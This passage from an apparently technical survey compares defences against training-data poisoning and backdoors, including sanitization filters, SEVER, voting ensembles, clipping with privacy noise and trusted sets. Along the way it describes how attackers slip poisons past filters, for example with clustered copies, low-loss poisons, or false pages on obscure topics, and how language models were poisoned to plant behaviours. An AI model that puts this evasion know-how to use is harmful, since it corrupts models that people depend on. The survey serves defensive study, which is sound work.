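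Loss-based filters also discard clean text, and for large models the benefit may be smaller than developers assume. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared models trained on raw web text with models trained on filtered versions of it. Their smallest pool had 670 million tokens, and the strictest filter kept 2.1% of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw text when trained long enough, with many passes through the data.

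Mohri and colleagues found that even deliberate junk did little harm. They added documents made of random strings and documents with shuffled words to the training data. The larger models performed almost as well with the random strings as without them, and some improved with the shuffled documents, which still contain information about what words occur together.

For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on raw text would overtake training on text selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so filtering is still useful for now.

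Their explanation for the result is that a large enough model can handle junk in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, and their simplified mathematical model behaves this way. This is less reassuring about poison, because the same spare capacity could let a model store a triggered behaviour without losing quality elsewhere.

Mohri and colleagues also make an exception for text that looks normal but gives wrong answers. Enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model of any size the wrong capital. They argue that such text is rare on the web. When they searched for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least 12 to 1. An adversary can avoid being outnumbered by choosing a subject that hardly anyone else has written about, where a few hundred false pages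 could be the majority.

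## How do robust losses compare with other defences?

A robust loss weights each example only by its loss under the current model, which an adversary can often keep low. Other defences use different information, such as where an example's inputs lie, whether its gradient aligns with others, or whether separately trained models agree. They also have extra requirements, such as more computation, more data or a sample known to be clean.

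### Filtering the data before training

Many developers remove suspicious examples before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much damage any attack could do to a classifier protected this way. They studied two filters for two-class problems. The sphere filter discards an example whose inputs are too far from the centre of its class. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the two class centres.

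Their bound relies on the fact that training minimises the total loss. Suppose the adversary adds εn poisons to n clean examples, so that ε is measured relative to the clean data. Pick any model θ, and let M be the highest loss an example can have under θ and still pass the filter. Whatever poisons the adversary chooses, the total loss of θ divided by n is at most

(average clean loss of θ) + ε · M

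Training finds a model whose total loss is no higher than this. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone can't exceed it. If θ has an average clean loss of 0.02 and M is 0.2, then after adding poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean set, the trained model's average clean loss is at most 0.08. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The search also produces a candidate attack, which shows how close the bound is to the worst case.

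The bound is approximate because it assumes that test loss is close to training loss and that the filter removes little useful clean data. Computing it also requires the clean dataset, so a developer can use it to compare filters on known data but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

Two image datasets were hard to attack when the filters knew the true class centres. At 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and at most 10% for dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised either error above 4%. But on IMDB reviews, which have almost 90,000 word features, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Most of those words are irrelevant to the task, which gives the adversary many ways to build a harmful example that still passes the filter.

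A real developer has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. Poisons can then move the centres, which rotates the slab and lets through examples that the original filter would have rejected. A cutoff based on a scale that poisons have inflated has the same weakness. With 30% poison, the error on 1s and 7s rose to 40%, but the filters still worked at 5% poison or less.

The bound also excludes every redescending loss, because it holds only for convex losses. With a non-convex loss, an adversary might lead training into a local minimum where the total loss is higher than at θ.

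A year later, the same researchers attacked the sphere and slab filters and three others in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). One of the three removed the examples with the highest training loss, another those far from their nearest neighbours, and the third those outside the low-dimensional space that contains most of the data. Each filter discarded 5% of each class. Adding 3% poison still raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews.

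One reason is that a filter that looks for isolated examples misses a poison surrounded by its own copies. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with two classes, copies of two distinct poisons can do as much harm as any more varied set. The adversary can also choose a harmful model in advance and use only poisons that fit it well. If the attack works, the developer's model ends up close to the chosen one, so the poisons have a low loss. The loss filter reduced the damage on the Enron data by only a few percentage points.

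These attackers had the considerable advantage of knowing the clean data, the test set and the training method. Koh and colleagues also ran the filters one at a time, so their results don't show how much damage the attacks would do if a developer used all five together. Some data also remained hard to attack, since one of their attacks had almost no effect on the classifier for 1s and 7s.

### Looking for gradients that line up

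SEVER starts from the observation that poisons can change a model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, turn this into a filter that works with any ordinary training method:

1. Train the model on all the remaining data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
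3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove some of the examples with the highest scores, then return to step 1.

The earlier example in 10,000 dimensions, where 1% of the points are poisons at an ordinary distance from the centre, shows why this can work when distances don't reveal the poisons. When the model is a mean, the gradients are the points measured from the current estimate. They vary most along the direction the poisons share, where a poison scores about 9,800 and a typical clean point about 2.

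In theory, SEVER stops when the remaining variance is small enough. If clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the average clean gradient at the final parameters is at most on the order of σ√ε, however many parameters the model has. For a convex loss, this means the model is close to the best one, but for a neural network it means only that small changes to the parameters would bring little improvement on clean data.

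For linear regression, the theory requires an unrealistic amount of data. The number of examples grows like d⁵/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the contamination rate. With 500 features and 10% contamination, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constant factors. The experiments used a few thousand examples and a simpler procedure, which ran for a fixed number of rounds and removed a fixed share of the data in each. That share depended on the true contamination rate, which a developer would have to guess.

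Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a regression task, predicting how strongly 3,084 drug compounds affect a protein. The poisons were near-copies of one artificial example, designed to make the model predict zero for every compound. The mean squared error was 1.23 on clean data. When the poisons equalled 10% of the clean data, the error was 1.42 with SEVER and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, which included removing the examples with the highest loss. Most of the alternative filters did worse than no filter because they mainly removed clean data.

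SEVER was tested on spam filtering against Koh and colleagues' attacks. With 1% poison, its highest error across all attack settings was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives. In a similar test on artificial data with 1.5% poison, filtering by loss gave an error above 30%, while SEVER was nearly as accurate as a model trained on clean data. Even when the researchers picked the attack settings that hurt SEVER most, its error was at most 9.1%, compared with 5.8% on clean data.

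With 3% poison in the spam data, six of 48 attacks pushed SEVER's error well above 7%, to as much as 13.5%. Some of the poisons were hidden at first, because the model classified them correctly and their gradients were zero. Once SEVER removed other poisons, the model began to misclassify the hidden ones. A third round of filtering caught most of them and brought the error back to 7.4% or less for all six attacks.

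SEVER can make the same mistake as trimming. In the earlier example with six clean points on the line y = x and four poisons at (6, 12), each poison pulls on the slope with a force of 13.9. The clean points at 5 and 6 pull the other way with forces of 15.3 and 22.1, so SEVER removes them first. In the 2026 attacks on regression, SEVER and TRIM mostly did worse against stealthy poisons than using no defence, while BayesClean did better at high contamination rates.

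Very rare poisons are difficult for a different reason. They raise the variance in their shared direction by about ε times their squared distance from the clean average. If 0.00016% of the gradients are poisoned, they must lie about 790 standard deviations from that average to double the variance. A backdoor that needs so few examples can leave little trace in the variance. SEVER also has to store or repeatedly compute a gradient for every example, which takes little memory or compute for a linear model but a great deal for a large language model.

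### Voting among separately trained models

Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through and limit how many models it can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding a poisoned example can't move any other example to a different part. Each added or deleted example therefore affects one model and at most one vote.

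Suppose 15 models classify an image, and 9 vote for dog, 4 for cat and 2 for horse. In the worst case, each poison turns one vote for dog into a vote for cat, which narrows the gap by two. Dog still wins 7 to 6 after two poisons but loses 6 to 7 after three, so the prediction is certified against two. In general, the certified number is half the gap between the top two classes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes one example and adds another.

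This guarantee holds regardless of what the poisons look like, how well they fit or what the clean data are like. It also applies when the developer has only the poisoned data. For example, if the vote is certified against two changes and the dataset contains at most two poisons, training on the clean data alone would have given the same answer.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table's last column gives the largest number of added or deleted examples for which at least half the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

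| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

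Digits are so easy to classify that a model can learn a lot from 50 images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, protecting half the predictions against nine changes among the 50,000 training images lowers accuracy to 70%, from about 95% with ordinary training. The problem is much easier if the adversary can change only labels, because all the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images. In this setting, Levine and Feizi certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels, with an accuracy of 89%.

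Later work has improved the certificates somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyses the models to calculate how far poisoned labels can change them, instead of assuming that one poison always controls a vote. There may be little room for larger gains. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the best possible learner needs m clean examples to make a prediction reliably, no defence can tolerate more than about n/m poisons among n examples. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

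Some datasets are too sparse for defences that divide the training data into parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks of linked items in which only a few items have labels. When the adversary could change both labels and links, such a defence could use only about ten parts and could certify almost no predictions against even one change.

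*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) extends voting to regression by taking the median of the models' predictions. Suppose five models value a house at $200,000, $210,000, $215,000, $220,000 and $300,000, and the owner wants a guarantee that the estimate stays below $250,000. The median is $215,000. One poison can replace any one prediction with an enormous one, but this raises the median only to $220,000. Two poisons can raise it to $300,000, so the guarantee holds against one poison but not two. With an odd number T of models, the number of poisons covered is the number of predictions within the limit minus (T + 1)/2. In experiments on several datasets, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to half the predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted, and up to 30% with 4% corrupted.

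Taking the median of several models' predictions minimises the sum of absolute residuals, so this defence also uses a robust loss, but applies it to predictions instead of training examples. A poisoned example has no more effect when the model trained on it fits it perfectly, because the defence depends on whether that model's predictions differ from the others'.

The certificate also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. Each certificate applies to only one input, so a large majority for a clean image doesn't guarantee one for the same image with a trigger.

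### Voting on text

Votes are harder to count for a language model, because changing one token can change everything that follows. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token in turn. This lets them certify either that poisoning changes no token or that it doesn't cause a particular harmful output. The second guarantee can hold against more poisons. In the vote of 9 for dog, 4 for cat and 2 for horse, three poisons can make the models choose cat, but making them choose horse takes four.

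They fine-tuned 500 copies of a small model to choose among software tools by vote, giving each copy 100 of 50,000 examples. For the typical request, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the vote choose a different valid tool, which is almost the highest number that 500 votes can guarantee. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But on a single graphics card, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all the copies in parallel would remove the delay but wouldn't reduce the amount of computing.

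Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of a preference dataset so that models would bring a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into their answers. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% against a vote among 20. With so much poison, all 20 models presumably trained on some of it, so the certificates guaranteed nothing. Voting may have helped because each model trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. If the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack were spread over 20 models, each would get about 12, far fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. But nobody is likely to pretrain 20 large models on a twentieth of the data each, so voting is more practical for fine-tuning.

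### Limiting each example's gradient

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C and leaves its direction unchanged:

g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Gradient clipping limits the influence of individual examples only if the developer clips each example's gradient before averaging. Developers often clip a batch's average gradient to keep training stable, but this doesn't stop one large gradient from dominating the average.

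For linear regression with squared loss, an example's gradient has length |r| · ‖x‖, where r is the residual and x the inputs. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length C therefore has exactly the same effect as using a Huber loss with threshold C/‖x‖ for that example. Larger inputs get a lower threshold, so clipping also limits the influence of extreme inputs, which ordinary Huber loss does not.

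Clipping makes a large difference in the earlier example, where least squares and absolute loss both gave an almost flat line for clean points at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and a poison at (100, 0). With C = 1, the poison pulls the slope down with a force of 1. At a slope of s, the clean points pull it up with a combined force of (1 + 4 + 9)(1 − s), as long as none of them reaches the limit. The forces balance at s = 0.93. A second poison in the same place would lower the slope to 0.8, and a third would lower it to 0.

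However, clipping shares Huber loss's other weakness, because a clipped example still contributes a gradient of length C, and an example with a shorter gradient isn't affected at all. In the 10,000-dimensional example, the poisoned gradients are no longer than the clean ones, so clipping shortens both equally. If a fraction ε of the gradients are poisoned and these all point in the same direction, they can still move the average by εC at every step. Once a classifier has learned a backdoor, the backdoored images have short gradients, which clipping doesn't change.

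Differentially private training adds random noise to the clipped gradients. Its original purpose is to keep anyone from working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. By definition, adding or removing any single example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^λ, though practical versions allow a small probability that this limit fails. With m poisons, the factor is at most e^(mλ).

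Suppose λ is 0.1 and training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with a certain backdoor. With 10 poisons, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million, however the adversary designs them. With 250, the factor is e²⁵, about 72 billion, so the guarantee is worthless. A smaller λ would cover more poisons but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The noise also hides rare clean examples, because the definition applies equally to them and to poisons. Like voting, differential privacy gives a guarantee against up to a certain number of poisons of any kind, but lowers the model's accuracy.

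### Relying on a small trusted set

A developer who has even a few hundred examples known to be clean can compare the rest of the data with them. Several backdoor defences that track losses or split the data depend on such a set. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when some poisoned examples get into it.

| Defence | Purpose | Poison in trusted set | Result with clean set | Result with poison |
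|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.1% found |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% (chance is 50%) | 62.8% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

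According to the paper's summary, these defences are badly weakened even when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned. However, only the I-BAU test used less than 1%, and two others used exactly 1%. The tests of Neural Cleanse and MW-Net used much more poison, and MW-Net's accuracy was still far above the 70% reached by ordinary training.

Checking the trusted set by hand helps against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from data-labelling companies to inspect small sets of images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors caught about 90% of the images with false labels. But the inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisons, close to the rate expected from guessing, when the adversary had altered the image and left the label correct.

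Meta-Sift tries to find a clean set automatically by looking for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other, on the theory that poisoned data follow different patterns from clean data. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. A small network calculates the weight from the example's loss. This weighting is close to a robust loss, except that Meta-Sift learns the shape of the weight curve instead of fixing it beforehand. Meta-Sift repeats the process five times, averages the weights over randomly altered copies of each image, and keeps the examples with the highest weights in each class.

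On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift took less than ten minutes to pick 1,000 images, with no poisons among them in any of the 12 attacks tested. Five existing filters gave mixed results, and in many cases they picked more poisons than a random sample would contain. Meta-Sift's sets were clean enough for other defences to use. In one test, the Frequency Detector found 89.3% of the poisons with a truly clean set, 88.5% with Meta-Sift's set and 44.9% with a random one.

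Meta-Sift works because it can select only a small part of the data. On the traffic signs, it could select up to about 10% of the data without including any poison under one label-flipping attack, but only about 5% under a clean-label backdoor attack. It also assumes that most of the data are clean, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat it. An adversary who knew about Meta-Sift would look for poisoned examples on which a model trained on clean data already has a low loss.

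If poisons are very rare, a developer may not need Meta-Sift to assemble a trusted set. When 0.01% of the data are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no poison. At 1%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. An adversary may still be able to target the sample if it comes from one known source.

### Defences and threats

In the table, a dash marks a pairing for which the evidence above gives no clear answer.

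| Defence | Gross outliers | Inlier poisons | Clustered poisons | Backdoors | Very few poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber or absolute loss | Good if inputs are clean | Weak | Weak | Weak | Small average error, but backdoors survive |
| Redescending or trimmed loss | Good from a good starting point | Weak | Fails at high rates | Works only before the model learns the trigger | Small average error, but backdoors survive |
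| Filtering before training | Good | Depends on the dataset | Weak | – | – |
| SEVER | Good | Good at low rates if gradients align | Good at low rates | – | Weak |
| Voting | Certified up to a count | Certified up to a count | Certified up to a count | Certified for each input | Best case |
| Clipping alone | Good, even with extreme inputs | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Clipping with privacy noise | Bounded up to a count | Bounded up to a count | Bounded up to a count | Bounded up to a count | Best case |
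| Trusted set | Good | Depends on the method | – | Often good if the set is clean | Set is easier to keep clean |

Developers can combine these defences, but researchers have mostly compared them with each other. Steinhardt and colleagues used the sphere and slab filters together, and Zeng and colleagues paired Meta-Sift with detectors that need a trusted set. Diakonikolas and colleagues centred the drug data using a robust estimate of the mean before running SEVER. Some combinations include a robust loss. Hammouda and colleagues proved a guarantee for Welsch loss after a filter on the inputs, and Minchev and colleagues proved one for Huber loss after a filter on the tails. Nojavan and colleagues added early stopping to SWAPE, but this didn't help.

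A voting scheme could also use a robust loss. The certificate holds for any training method that always gives the same model from the same data, so each of the k models could use a trimmed or redescending loss. This might stop some poisons from changing a vote. The standard certificate wouldn't reflect that benefit, because it is calculated as if every poison changes the vote of the model trained on it. The certificate would grow only if the robust loss made the models agree more often. They might agree less if the loss also discarded clean data, because each model has so few examples.
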